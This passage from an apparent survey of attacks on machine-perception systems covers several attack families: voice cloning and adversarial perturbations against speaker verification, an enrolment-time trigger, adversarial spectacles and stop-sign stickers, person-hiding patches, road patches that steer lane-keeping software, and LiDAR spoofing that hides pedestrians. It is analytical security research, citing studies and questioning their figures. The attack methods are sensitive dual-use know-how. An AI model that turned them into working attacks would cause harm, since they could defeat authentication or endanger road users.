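The simplest attack is to replay a recording of the victim, but the attacker needs a recording of the right words. Voice cloning removes that limit. As Wang, Yan and colleagues explain in their 2023 survey, text-to-speech software takes the words from a text, while voice conversion takes them from another person's speech. Both add characteristics extracted from samples of the victim's voice, and neither requires knowledge of the verification model.

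A good clone scores about as high as the owner, so a stricter threshold hardly helps. In the example above, a threshold of 0.70 would accept 88% of clones that scored exactly like the owner. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) reports a verification system with an equal error rate of 2.5% against ordinary impostors. Against the most effective synthetic and converted voices, the rate rose to over 50%, which is no better than chance.

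Developers responded with spoofing countermeasures, separate models that judge whether speech came from a person or a machine. ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that began in 2015, measures how well these countermeasures work. The fifth edition, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), used recordings that volunteers had made on their own equipment instead of the studio recordings of earlier years. Contributors of cloned voices could also test them against stand-in detectors and tune them to work better.

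Two detectors that had done well in earlier editions of the challenge now had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry trained only on the challenge's own data reached 8.6%. When teams could use outside data and large pre-trained speech models, the best entry reached 2.6%. At that rate, if 50 of 1,000 calls were fake, the detector would miss about one fake and wrongly flag about 25 genuine callers.

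That assumes a well-chosen threshold, and many of the best entries would have failed with the one the organisers had fixed in advance. The organisers assumed that 5% of calls are fake and set the penalty for accepting a fake at ten times the penalty for refusing a genuine caller. In 100 calls, refusing every genuine caller would then add up to a penalty of 95 and accepting every fake to a penalty of 50, a ratio of 1.9. If a score is the logarithm of how many times better the recording fits genuine speech than fake speech, the threshold with the lowest expected penalty is −ln(1.9), or about −0.64. Several leading teams submitted scores between 0 and 1 instead. Those scores are all above −0.64, so these teams' detectors, including the one with the 2.6% error rate, would have accepted every fake. The challenge encouraged but didn't require scores on the logarithmic scale. Rescaling them is fairly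 easy, but a bank that installed such a detector with this threshold and didn't rescale the scores would have no protection.

The cloned voices in ASVspoof 5 were tuned against stand-in detectors rather than the teams' own, so 2.6% probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve. Seven of the sixteen attacks in the final test added an adversarial filter to a cloned voice. Some used Malafide, which targets the countermeasure, and some used Malacopula, which targets the speaker check. Malacopula made even the weakest voice converter in the set a greater threat to the speaker check. The full evaluation, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, covers 53 teams and confirms that detection gets worse under adversarial attacks and when a neural network has compressed the audio. Honest callers' recordings may be compressed too.

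In *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) describe existing countermeasures as largely reactive and open to adaptive attacks. For example, *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021), from the University of Waterloo in Canada, claimed the first practical adversarial attack on such countermeasures. The attack needed no access to their parameters and was carried out both through a smartphone app and in a phone conversation.

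In 2023, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo identified the traces that give away computer-generated speech and wrote a program to remove them. IT Brew's *university of waterloo team breaks voice authentication systems* (2023) reports that they tested it on five speaker-verification systems, including Amazon Connect Voice ID, a commercial service for call centres. According to the university's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, the widely repeated success rate of 99% after six attempts applies only to some of the less sophisticated systems.

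*Cybercriminals can break voice authentication with 99% success rate*, a Help Net Security article with a rather misleading headline, reports that a single four-second attack on Amazon's service succeeded 10% of the time, and that the rate rose to over 40% within thirty seconds. Repetition alone could account for most of that increase. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance, at least one of five attempts would succeed 41% of the time, and at least one of two 19% of the time. A call centre that asks for another form of identification after the second failure would therefore roughly halve the risk. Hengartner advised companies that rely on voice alone to add further or stronger checks.

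Attackers also need less recorded speech than before. The University of Waterloo said a voice could be convincingly copied from as little as five minutes of it, whereas Wang, Delgado and colleagues put the requirement at a few seconds in their 2026 evaluation.

### Perturbations that change who the system hears

A clone sounds like the victim to everybody. An adversarial perturbation can instead leave a voice sounding like someone else to people while the system hears the victim. FakeBob, the attack by Chen and colleagues, does this without access to the model's parameters. It needs a service that returns a similarity score, S(x), along with its decision. For speaker verification, FakeBob minimises

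max(θ − S(x), −κ)

where θ is the threshold and κ is a safety margin. With κ at zero, the program stops as soon as the system accepts the voice. A larger κ pushes the score further above the threshold, which makes the result more likely to transfer to another model.

The attacker doesn't know θ, so FakeBob estimates it. The program starts with a rejected voice, sets a target a little above that voice's score, and perturbs the voice until it gets there. If the system still refuses, the program raises the target again. The score of the first accepted voice is the estimate. In one test the real threshold was 1.45 and the estimate 1.47, which took about ten minutes. (The systems in this test used an older scoring method whose values can exceed 1.)

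FakeBob estimates the slope of the score by querying the system with 50 randomly altered versions of the voice and giving more weight to the noise that raised the score. Against an open-source verification model, this took an average of 84 rounds, or 4,200 queries. It took about 1,550 queries when the attacker and victim were the same sex, and about 6,750 when they were not.

Chen and colleagues had set lenient thresholds for the open-source models, which accepted around 10% of ordinary impostors, much like the first row of the table above. But FakeBob also succeeded in every attempt against Talentedsoft, a Chinese commercial service that wrongly accepted only 0.15% of strangers.

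A smart speaker in someone's home doesn't reveal its model's scores, and querying it thousands of times is tedious. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2023), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, describes an attack that needs no queries. The attacker starts with one recorded sentence of the victim's speech and uses voice conversion to produce many synthetic sentences in the same voice, which the researchers call parrot speech. The attacker then trains a surrogate model on these sentences and uses it to compute the perturbation. The researchers also had listeners rate different kinds of added sound from 1 to 7, and chose the kinds that transferred best to other models with the least loss of quality.

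| Attack and target | How the sound reached the system | Queries to the target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeBob, open-source verification | File | About 4,200 | 99% |
| FakeBob, Talentedsoft verification | File | About 2,500 | 100% |
| FakeBob, Microsoft Azure, picking among five speakers | File | None, by transfer | 26% |
| The FakeBob files that had worked on Azure | Played, recorded on a phone and submitted | None | 70% |
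| FakeBob, Azure verification with set phrases | File | None, by transfer | 1 of 200 |
| Parrot-trained examples, open-source models | File | None | 45.8% to 80.8% |
| Parrot-trained examples, HomePod, Echo and Google Home | Over the air | None | 47.9% to 58.3% |

Chen and colleagues measured the 70% success rate for Azure by playing only files that had already fooled the service, and they recorded them on an iPhone one metre from the loudspeaker in a fairly quiet room. An attacker starting from scratch could expect a success rate of about 18% (70% of 26%). Against an open-source model in the same room, FakeBob's success rate fell from 100% at one metre to 70% at two, 40% at four and 10% at eight. At eight metres, the system also rejected 32% of the enrolled speakers' ordinary recordings.

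Adversarial recordings sometimes passed more often than genuine ones. When recordings were played over the air, one older model rejected 62% of the genuine recordings from enrolled speakers and none of the adversarial ones. Distance and noise lower a genuine speaker's score, but an attacker can compensate by designing a recording with a margin above the threshold.

FakeBob's altered recordings, like those used to attack speech recognition, were easier to notice if they were designed to work when played aloud. In a listening test, 10.7% of answers reported noise in ordinary recordings, 20.2% in altered recordings that worked only as files, and 84.8% in those that worked when played aloud. Listeners were less sure who was speaking. When they compared an ordinary recording with an altered one by the same speaker, 54.6% said the voices matched, compared with 53.7% for two ordinary recordings.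 A bystander would therefore probably notice something odd but would not hear the victim's voice.

An attacker who can produce convincing parrot speech could play it directly to the smart speaker instead of using parrot-trained examples. The perturbation is worth adding only if people nearby would recognise the victim's voice, or if the device rejects synthetic speech but fails to detect the perturbation. In an empty house, or on a telephone call handled only by software, playing the plain clone is simpler. The FakeBob figures date from 2019 and may not hold for the more resistant products that Wang, Yan and colleagues tested in 2023.

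### Why a fixed passphrase is harder

Some systems accept any speech and others require a set phrase. With a set phrase, the model compares the same sounds each time, so differences between two recordings mostly reflect the speaker. With free speech, the model has to separate the voice from the words, because one person saying two different words may sound less alike than two people saying the same word. Set phrases therefore give good accuracy from short recordings. They also constrain attackers, who can't choose the sentence that is easiest to alter and have to keep the required words recognisable while changing the apparent speaker.

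The Azure results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts on the version with ten permitted phrases, and the service refused 190 of them with the message "error, too noisy". It judged the other ten and accepted one, which the researchers report as a success rate of 10%, though it is 0.5% of all attempts. The noise check stopped most attempts before the passphrase could matter, and Chen and colleagues suspect it would also refuse honest customers calling from noisy places.

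A fixed passphrase mainly hinders perturbations, which are probably not what a bank should worry about most. It makes replay easier, because one good recording of the owner saying it will work every time. Asking for a new phrase on each call defeats a recording but not text-to-speech software, which can produce any phrase.

### A trigger planted at enrolment

Wang, Yan and colleagues describe FenceSitter, an attack on the stored voice profile. The attacker gets an imperceptible sound into the speech that the victim records at enrolment. The same sound later helps the attacker pass as the victim, without access to the model's parameters or careful timing. Enrolment may happen in a living room, which is easier to reach than a company's training data.

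A simplified calculation shows why this could work. Let the owner's voice be (1, 0, 0), the attacker's voice (0, 1, 0) and the trigger's contribution (0, 0, 1). If the trigger plays throughout enrolment, the profile becomes (1, 0, 1). The owner later scores 0.71 without the trigger, while the attacker scores 0 without it and 0.50 with it. A threshold of 0.45 therefore accepts both the owner and an attacker who plays the trigger, and the owner notices nothing.

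A threshold of 0.60 would keep the attacker out unless they play the trigger at twice the strength, which raises the score to 0.63 but makes the sound easier to hear. If the trigger is present in only one of five enrolment sentences, the profile is about (1, 0, 0.2) and the attacker scores 0.14. The attacker therefore has to be there, or have a loudspeaker there, for most of the enrolment, which usually happens once and lasts a minute or two. A housemate could do that far more easily than a stranger.

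### Altered faces

Face recognition uses the same kind of vectors and thresholds. With the earlier vectors, a person avoids recognition by lowering their score from 0.89 to below 0.60. To impersonate someone, a stranger must raise their score against that person from 0.44 to above 0.60. Far fewer changes will work for impersonation because the result has to match one particular person.

Impersonation is easier when a system compares a face or voice with a list of people instead of one person. Suppose a door camera compares each visitor with 1,000 employees, and each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, a stranger matches at least one employee 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Such a system therefore needs a much stricter match threshold than a phone that checks only for its owner. Even with that threshold, an attacker willing to pass as any employee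 has 1,000 chances to match.

A person can't change every pixel of their own face, so a physical attack confines the perturbation to something they can wear, such as the frames of a pair of spectacles. In the notation used earlier, the attacker solves

minimise E[ L(f(t(x + m · δ)), y) ]

where m is 1 for pixels on the frames and 0 everywhere else. As before, the average runs over changes of angle, light and distance. Because the frames cover only a small part of the picture, the colours on them have to change a great deal, but gaudy spectacles are not suspicious in themselves.

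The pattern on the spectacles depends on the wearer's face as well as the model, so another person wearing them couldn't expect the same result. By contrast, the sunglasses that Wenger and colleagues used as a backdoor trigger work because someone has tampered with the model's training.

### False video behind the camera

Opening a bank account remotely often requires photographing an identity document and then recording a short video of one's face. An impostor can hold a mask, a photograph or a screen up to the phone's camera, which is called a presentation attack. In an injection attack, software or hardware replaces the camera's images with other footage, such as a video of the victim, before they reach the program that checks them.

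Injection suits remote checks because the applicant controls the phone or computer. To inject video into an office's wall camera, an attacker would first need access to the cable or network. An attacker on a telephone line can likewise send fake speech into the line without playing it through the air, and one part of ASVspoof 5 tests this case.

The injected video can be an old recording, or a deepfake that puts the victim's face over the attacker's as the attacker moves. A request to turn the head exposes the recording but not necessarily the deepfake. Liveness detection that looks for screen edges, reflections or the flatness of paper finds none of these, because no screen or paper was in front of the camera. The attacker also again controls every pixel, so a perturbation that a camera would have blurred away arrives intact, apart from any compression the app applies. To detect the injection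 itself, the bank needs evidence that the video came from a real camera, but the attacker controls the phone that would have to supply it.

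## Printed patterns and light aimed at cameras

An attacker who injects video controls every pixel, but fooling a passing car or a security camera usually requires changing something in front of the lens, such as the surface of a sign, a T-shirt or the road, or the light that falls on them.

### Hiding an object and making one appear

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, which in many experiments has already been cropped to the object. An object detector also has to find the object, which may be anywhere in the picture and of any size. YOLO v2, an openly available detector, divides the picture into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, it estimates the probability p that the box contains an object and the probability q of each kind of object. It keeps the box if p · q for the most likely kind is above a threshold.

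Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the box around a stop sign has p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, which gives a score of 0.72. A sticker that cuts p to 0.25 lowers the score to 0.23. The detector then drops the box, even though "stop sign" is still by far the most likely label.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, call this a hiding attack. In an appearing attack, the detector reports an object the attacker chose where people see none. A hiding attack has to suppress every box that would reveal the object, so Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, minimised the highest stop-sign score among all the boxes. An appearing attack needs only one box to succeed, but its pattern has to imitate an object's features, which is harder than disrupting them.

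The attack also has to keep working as the camera moves. Zhao and colleagues cite a figure of about 20 metres for a car to brake from 60 km/h on a dry road, so a pattern that hides a stop sign only at closer range takes effect too late. Researchers therefore usually film the object from many distances and angles and report the share of video frames in which the attack worked.

### Stickers and posters on stop signs

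*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known sign experiment, which attacked classifiers using a method called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). RP2 extends expectation over transformation by using photographs of a real sign at different distances and angles as well as simulated changes. It confines the pattern to part of the sign and penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. To choose the part, the researchers first let the perturbation spread over the whole sign and looked at where it concentrated. They then shaped the stickers to resemble graffiti, which most people ignore.

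The attack aimed to make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Black and white blocks on the sign achieved this from all 15 camera positions in the stationary tests and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. Stickers resembling the graffiti "love" and "hate" worked from ten of the 15 positions, and all five failures were within 10 feet. Some successes were narrow. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the classifier gave the sign with blocks a 37% probability of being the speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign.

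The researchers had built the classifiers themselves and cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped the pictures roughly at random, the blocks' success rate fell from 100% to about 70%. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that signs made this way did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and can't place it very accurately, so the pattern reaches the rest of the network at a slightly different size and position each time.

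A year later, Eykholt's group adapted RP2 to attack detectors by moving and rotating the sign within the scene during optimisation. They tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
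| YOLO v2, white-box | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, by transfer | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These figures probably overstate how well the attack works. Eykholt and colleagues do not report how often the detectors missed an ordinary sign, which may also happen in some frames. To hide a sign from Faster R-CNN, the attack only had to push the detector's confidence below 80%, whereas the threshold for YOLO v2 was 10%. The videos also began only 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign, less than half the braking distance given above.

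In a preliminary test of an appearing attack, stickers on a cupboard and an office wall made YOLO v2 falsely detect stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

Zhao and colleagues extended the range to 25 metres and to angles of up to 60 degrees on either side. Their hiding attack disturbed the detector's internal layers as well as its final output, and they optimised it against backgrounds where the hidden object would normally appear. For appearing attacks, they nested two patterns, one for long distances and one for short. With full access to both models, they achieved success rates above 60% against YOLO v3 and above 78% against Faster R-CNN in different outdoor settings.

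### Whole signs seen from a moving car

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes complete signs made to the normal specifications for size and material. The researchers computed the patterns on YOLO v5 and simulated blur and low resolution to imitate a car's camera. Besides hiding a 40 km/h sign and making a 5 km/h sign appear, they tried to make the model misread the 40 km/h sign, either as any other sign or specifically as 60 km/h.

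The first row of the table comes from a test at 20 to 30 km/h. The other rows show how well those signs transferred to detectors the researchers trained on the same collection of Chinese traffic signs.

| Detector | Hidden | Appearing | Any wrong sign | Read as 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5, driving test | 96.5% | 60.5% | 90.5% | 92.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.0% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 58.6% |
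| SSD | 95.4% | 28.2% | 100% | 46.4% |
| RetinaNet | 71.0% | 11.9% | 52.2% | 2.0% |
| CenterNet | 97.6% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 0% |

Hiding attacks transfer well but appearing attacks do not, which fits the difference between spoiling features and imitating them. But the success rate per frame is a poor guide to how a product would behave. If a product stores any sign it detects and has twenty independent chances to detect one, as in the earlier example, an appearing attack that works in only 11.9% of frames would make it store a false sign 92% of the time. A hiding attack that works in 96.5% of frames would keep it from storing the real sign only 49% of the time. Real frames are not independent, so the gap is probably smaller. If a product instead goes by the majority of frames, as Eykholt and colleagues expected, hiding a sign becomes much easier than making one appear.

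Lighting also made a large difference. In daylight the appearing attack almost failed from 25 metres away, and at night reflections nearly stopped it within 10 metres. At distances of 25 to 30 metres, raising the altered sign from 1.5 to 5.5 metres above the ground increased the share of frames in which the detector read it as 60 km/h from 3% to 57%.

*Rogue Signs* (2018) describes adverts and logos altered so that a recognition model classified them as traffic signs, while to drivers they still looked like ordinary adverts. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time in drive-by tests.

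### Patches that hide people

People differ in clothes, build and posture, while stop signs all look alike. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of the body. They pasted it onto photographs of many people, varied its angle, size and brightness at random, and adjusted it to make the YOLO v2 detector miss as many people as possible. They compared three versions, which lowered different parts of the detector's score.

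| Patch | Share of people still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the probability of "person" | 77.6% |
| Lowers both probabilities | 39.3% |
| Lowers the probability that there is any object | 26.5% |

Lowering the probability of "person" tended to push the detector towards another label. One patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering the probability that any object is present avoids this, because no other label can replace "person".

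The first row is 100% by definition because Thys and colleagues used the detector's own output as the correct answer. All the figures come from patches added digitally to photographs. The evidence for the printed patch is video footage, in which it seems to work quite well if the person holds it in the right place. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. A burglar would therefore have to know which detector the building uses and keep the board facing the camera, and a guard watching the screen would still see a person carrying the printed board.

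Later researchers printed such patterns on T-shirts, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023). That survey also describes a patch that can hide objects without touching them, from anywhere in the picture. It cut a YOLO detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 65.7% to 0.02%. According to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), other groups have camouflaged military equipment from aerial cameras with patches and used screens that switch between patches as the camera's viewpoint changes.

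Thermal cameras register heat, so printed colours have little effect on them. Researchers have still attacked thermal person detectors, first with small bulbs and more recently with the help of 3D models (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, 2026).

### Following a moving target

A drone that follows a person, or a car that monitors a cyclist, also needs a tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next. The tracker can make an attack easier. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Tracker Hijacking that alters only a few frames but causes lasting failures. A tracker predicts where an object will go from where it has been. If a few false boxes suggest that the cyclist is moving left, the tracker may search in the wrong place even after the false boxes stop.

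The evidence on trackers is further from real products than the evidence on signs. The survey's only 2025 physical attack on a single-object tracker, MFDA, had full access to the model and was tested in the driving simulator CARLA. TrackPGD, from 2024, used drone footage but altered the video's pixels directly. Li and colleagues list no test on a flying drone for either attack.

### Bending the lane

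Lane-keeping software finds the lines on the road, plots a path between them and steers along it. An attacker has to change the shape of the detected lane rather than a label, and fooling the software for one frame barely moves the car. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies a system whose steering angle can change by at most 1.25 degrees between frames. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres, and the car has to move 735 millimetres to leave its lane on a motorway.

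Each steering change also alters what the camera sees next. If the car drifts right, the next frame shows more of the road on the right, and a pattern computed for a car in the middle of the lane may no longer work. The researchers therefore simulated the car's movement during optimisation and updated the later frames to match. They couldn't compute a gradient through the steering software, so they optimised a simpler measure of how far the detected lane bends.

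The resulting patch resembles a dirty road repair. It uses only shades of grey, leaves the real lane lines intact and stays darker than they are, so drivers see the correct lane. In a user study, drivers did not find it suspicious.

The attack targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people use in real cars. In 80 scenarios built from recordings of real drives, it succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and pushed the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds or less on average. The average driver takes about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard, so even an attentive driver would often react too late. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time.

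This attack requires complete knowledge of the software, a recording of the chosen stretch of road from the same model of car, and a victim who drives at the speed limit with no other vehicle close ahead. Sato and colleagues also tested a real car by feeding a computed attack into its system instead of laying a patch on the road. With automatic emergency braking switched on, the car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials. Its other safety features didn't prevent a collision once the steering was wrong, but the trials didn't test whether a printed patch would work through a real camera or withstand rain and tyre marks.

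### Projected, infrared and flickering light

An attacker can use a projector to cast a computed pattern onto a sign, or a picture of a sign onto a blank wall, and then switch it off, whereas stickers stay on a sign for anyone to find. A projector can only add light, so it can turn red into pink but can't darken white letters, and bright sunlight washes the pattern out. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* describes an early demonstration in which Lovisotto and colleagues used a projector to create short-lived perturbations indoors.

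People nearby can see a projected pattern unless it is made with infrared light. Human vision ends at about 760 nanometres, while the usual camera sensors respond to wavelengths between 780 and 1,000. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) explains that cameras record this light as red, purple or magenta. Its attack targets sign classifiers with a persistence-of-vision display, in which rapidly changing lights merge into an image. An infrared-blocking filter in front of the sensor would presumably stop the attack.

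*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports average success rates above 90% from nearly all camera positions tested indoors. Success fell when the camera was far to one side and further back, because reflections of the infrared source were more prominent on the sign. The researchers also drove past a sign outdoors at 10 and 30 km/h, starting 30 metres away. They expect other sensors to be just as vulnerable because most respond similarly to infrared, but the recognition model and any filter also affect vulnerability.

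An attacker can use flickering light to spoil a camera's picture of a sign, because many cameras expose a picture row by row. If a camera takes 20 milliseconds to expose all its rows, a lamp that flickers 500 times a second completes ten cycles in that time. The picture then shows ten bright bands and ten dark ones, while people see a steady light. The effect depends on a short exposure. If each row collects light for two milliseconds, a full cycle of the lamp, every row gets the same amount and the bands disappear. Cameras use short exposures mainly in daylight, when sunlight also makes the bands fainter.

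### Tests on single cars

Most results so far come from open models running on researchers' computers. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and listed limited real-world testing among the main gaps. A few groups have tried their attacks on cars sold to the public.

In 2019, the Chinese company Tencent put white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines, and a Tesla on Autopilot followed the false lane. Sato and colleagues object that lane keeping is meant for roads with lines, so the test took the system outside its intended use. This makes the result weaker evidence about ordinary roads, though it matters less to a driver using Autopilot where the lines have worn away. Sato and colleagues mention no change by Tesla in their summary of the test.

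*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The researchers had no access to the car's model. They tailored their perturbations to speed-limit signs to make the changes less noticeable, then printed the altered signs. These consistently fooled the car's sign recognition in real driving.

The researchers also tested the whole signs from 2022 on a new 2021 car, whose system recognises only speed limits and displays a limit only after the car has passed the sign. It displayed 40 km/h after passing an ordinary sign, but did not display 40 after passing the version designed to hide the sign or the one designed to be read as any wrong sign. The researchers had computed both on YOLO v5 without knowing what model the car used, so the attacks transferred to a product. But they tested only one car, and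 a missing limit on the display does not show what the car would do if it used the limit to set its speed. They reported no car tests of the two harder attacks, which had transferred badly to some of the open detectors.

Their account of the car test doesn't mention a response from the maker. Zhao and colleagues did contact the developers of every detector they fooled and were still waiting for replies when they published.

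## False signals for LiDAR and radar, and attacks on combined sensors

Besides cameras, many self-driving cars carry LiDAR (light detection and ranging), which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. A sticker that only changes colours has little effect on either. But both sensors work by sending out a signal and detecting its reflection, and an attacker can supply a false reflection.

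### How a false return moves a point

LiDAR fires a short infrared pulse in a known direction and times the reflection. The pulse travels out and back, so

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

A LiDAR pulse reflected from a car 20 metres ahead returns after about 133 nanoseconds. If the sensor instead accepts a false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds later, it places that point 35 metres away, which is 15 metres too far. A false pulse that arrives before the real reflection makes the point appear closer.

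Thousands of such measurements in different directions form a point cloud, in which a detector looks for the shapes of cars and people. An attacker can move each point only along the line between it and the LiDAR. But by moving enough points, the attacker can form the shape of a car on an empty road (an injection attack) or scatter a real car's points until no recognisable shape remains (a removal attack).

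The earliest LiDAR spoofing attack, in 2015, recorded the sensor's pulses and sent them back. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues explain in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) that this can't create an object closer than the attacker's device, because resending a pulse only adds delay. In 2017, Shin and colleagues got around this limit by detecting the LiDAR's pulses, predicting the next one and timing their own to match. They created about ten false points. Other groups reached 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020, but faking a realistic car just ahead takes about 2,000 points.

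With so few points, attackers had to exploit weaknesses in the detector. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that the 2017 method alone produced no false obstacle in Apollo, an open driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers then computed where to put the points so that the model would mistake them for a vehicle. They claimed a 75% success rate, according to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020). *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) presented an attack that needed no knowledge of the model and used at most 200 points to create a false vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead.

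Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues then built a better spoofer that injected more than 6,000 points, enough to draw a whole car. This undermined several software defences that had assumed no attacker could do so. However, the injection attacks of 2017, 2019 and 2020 had all targeted the same LiDAR, Velodyne's VLP-16. The VLP-16 was also the only one of the seven models on which the team measured injection that let them draw a shape of their choice.

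### Timing variation and pulse fingerprinting

Many newer LiDARs randomly vary the time between pulses, mainly to avoid interference from other LiDARs. On one model, the interval ranged from 1.4 to 1.8 microseconds. An attacker who always guesses the midpoint can be off by up to 0.2 microseconds, which misplaces a point by up to 30 metres.

In simulations, attacks on detectors without this protection created a false car at least 80% of the time. With timing variation, the average fell to between 10% and 34% for seven of the nine detectors. For the other two it stayed at 90% or more. Those two had learned to recognise a car from as few as ten points, which made them easy to fool with scattered points but hard to hide a real car from. (The simulations may overstate the protection. The paper gives the largest error in the example above as 57.7 metres, apparently because its figures leave out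 the division by two.)

Pulse fingerprinting helps a LiDAR distinguish its own pulses from other light. Hesai's XT32 seems to send a pair of pulses for each measurement, vary the gap between them and accept only reflections with the right gap. Random pulses matched the gap often enough to inject only 113 points. That would still be enough to fool many detectors, and in simulation, limiting injection attacks to 100 points reduced their success by only 3% on average.

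An attacker can remove objects from LiDAR data without having to predict anything. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues sent pulses more frequently than the LiDAR did, so that a false return interfered with every measurement in the affected area and scattered the real points at random. In an outdoor test, five real cars disappeared from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. The researchers then simulated a car driving towards another at 40 km/h, with ten trials for each distance at which the attack began.

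| LiDAR | Protection | Collisions, attack starting at 15 m | Collisions, attack starting at 18 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (2016) | None | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Helios (2021) | Timing variation | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| XT32 (2020) | Pulse fingerprinting | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The researchers rate timing variation as highly effective against removal attacks because it made the detector miss fewer objects, but it didn't make the self-driving car any safer in these trials. Fingerprinting prevented every collision even though the detector still missed the other car in up to 32% of cases, probably because the tracking software kept tracking that car between detections.

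### Attacks on vehicles at speed

Until 2025, nobody had shown that an attacker could keep a laser on a LiDAR moving at normal road speed; the fastest target in earlier experiments moved at 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that tracked the LiDAR by the infrared light the LiDAR emits. They tested it on a private road against a human-driven car travelling at up to 60 km/h. They began the attack when the car was about 110 metres from the device, and tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane.

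The researchers also found a way to get past fingerprinting. A faster stream of pulses is more likely to match the required gap, but it overheats the laser and weakens its light, so they sent the fastest pulses only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In a stationary indoor test on two models that use fingerprinting, this removed 96% of the points in the target area for the XT32 and all of them for the AT128. The older method removed at most about 20%.

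The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The Livox Horizon has timing variation and the AT128 has fingerprinting. The rates with an attack are for 60 km/h, and the rates without one are calculated from the reported detection rates.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
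| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The Horizon result is strong because the pedestrian stayed hidden until the car was about 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at that speed. The AT128 result is weaker than it looks because, at 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. The researchers attribute the drop at close range mainly to their device failing to pick up some of the LiDAR's pulses, but the detector's poor performance without an attack makes the effect hard to measure.

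No driving software was in control during these fast runs. In separate tests, the researchers attacked a small vehicle that had an older LiDAR and was driven by Autoware, an open-source system. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the inflatable at 5 km/h. The attack also made it stop from 15 km/h for a wall that wasn't there. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues think the same outcomes are very likely at high speed, which is plausible but untested. Before publishing, they informed companies that use LiDAR in highly automated cars, and they noted that those companies may have protections of their own.

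*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because it needs precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor. The 2025 tests largely overcame the aiming problem, at least on a flat, straight road with a LiDAR at a known height. Flooding a LiDAR with pulses also avoids the need for tight timing. But the attacker still needs an unbroken line of sight, which traffic could easily block.

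Other attacks work without firing a laser at the sensor. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using mirrors to create false returns, an attack tested on one family of spinning LiDARs at low speed in dry weather. Fingerprinting might not help against this attack, since mirrors reflect the LiDAR's own light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) uses electromagnetic interference to disturb the LiDAR's circuits, including those that receive the light and steer the beam.

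### What better LiDAR protection would cost

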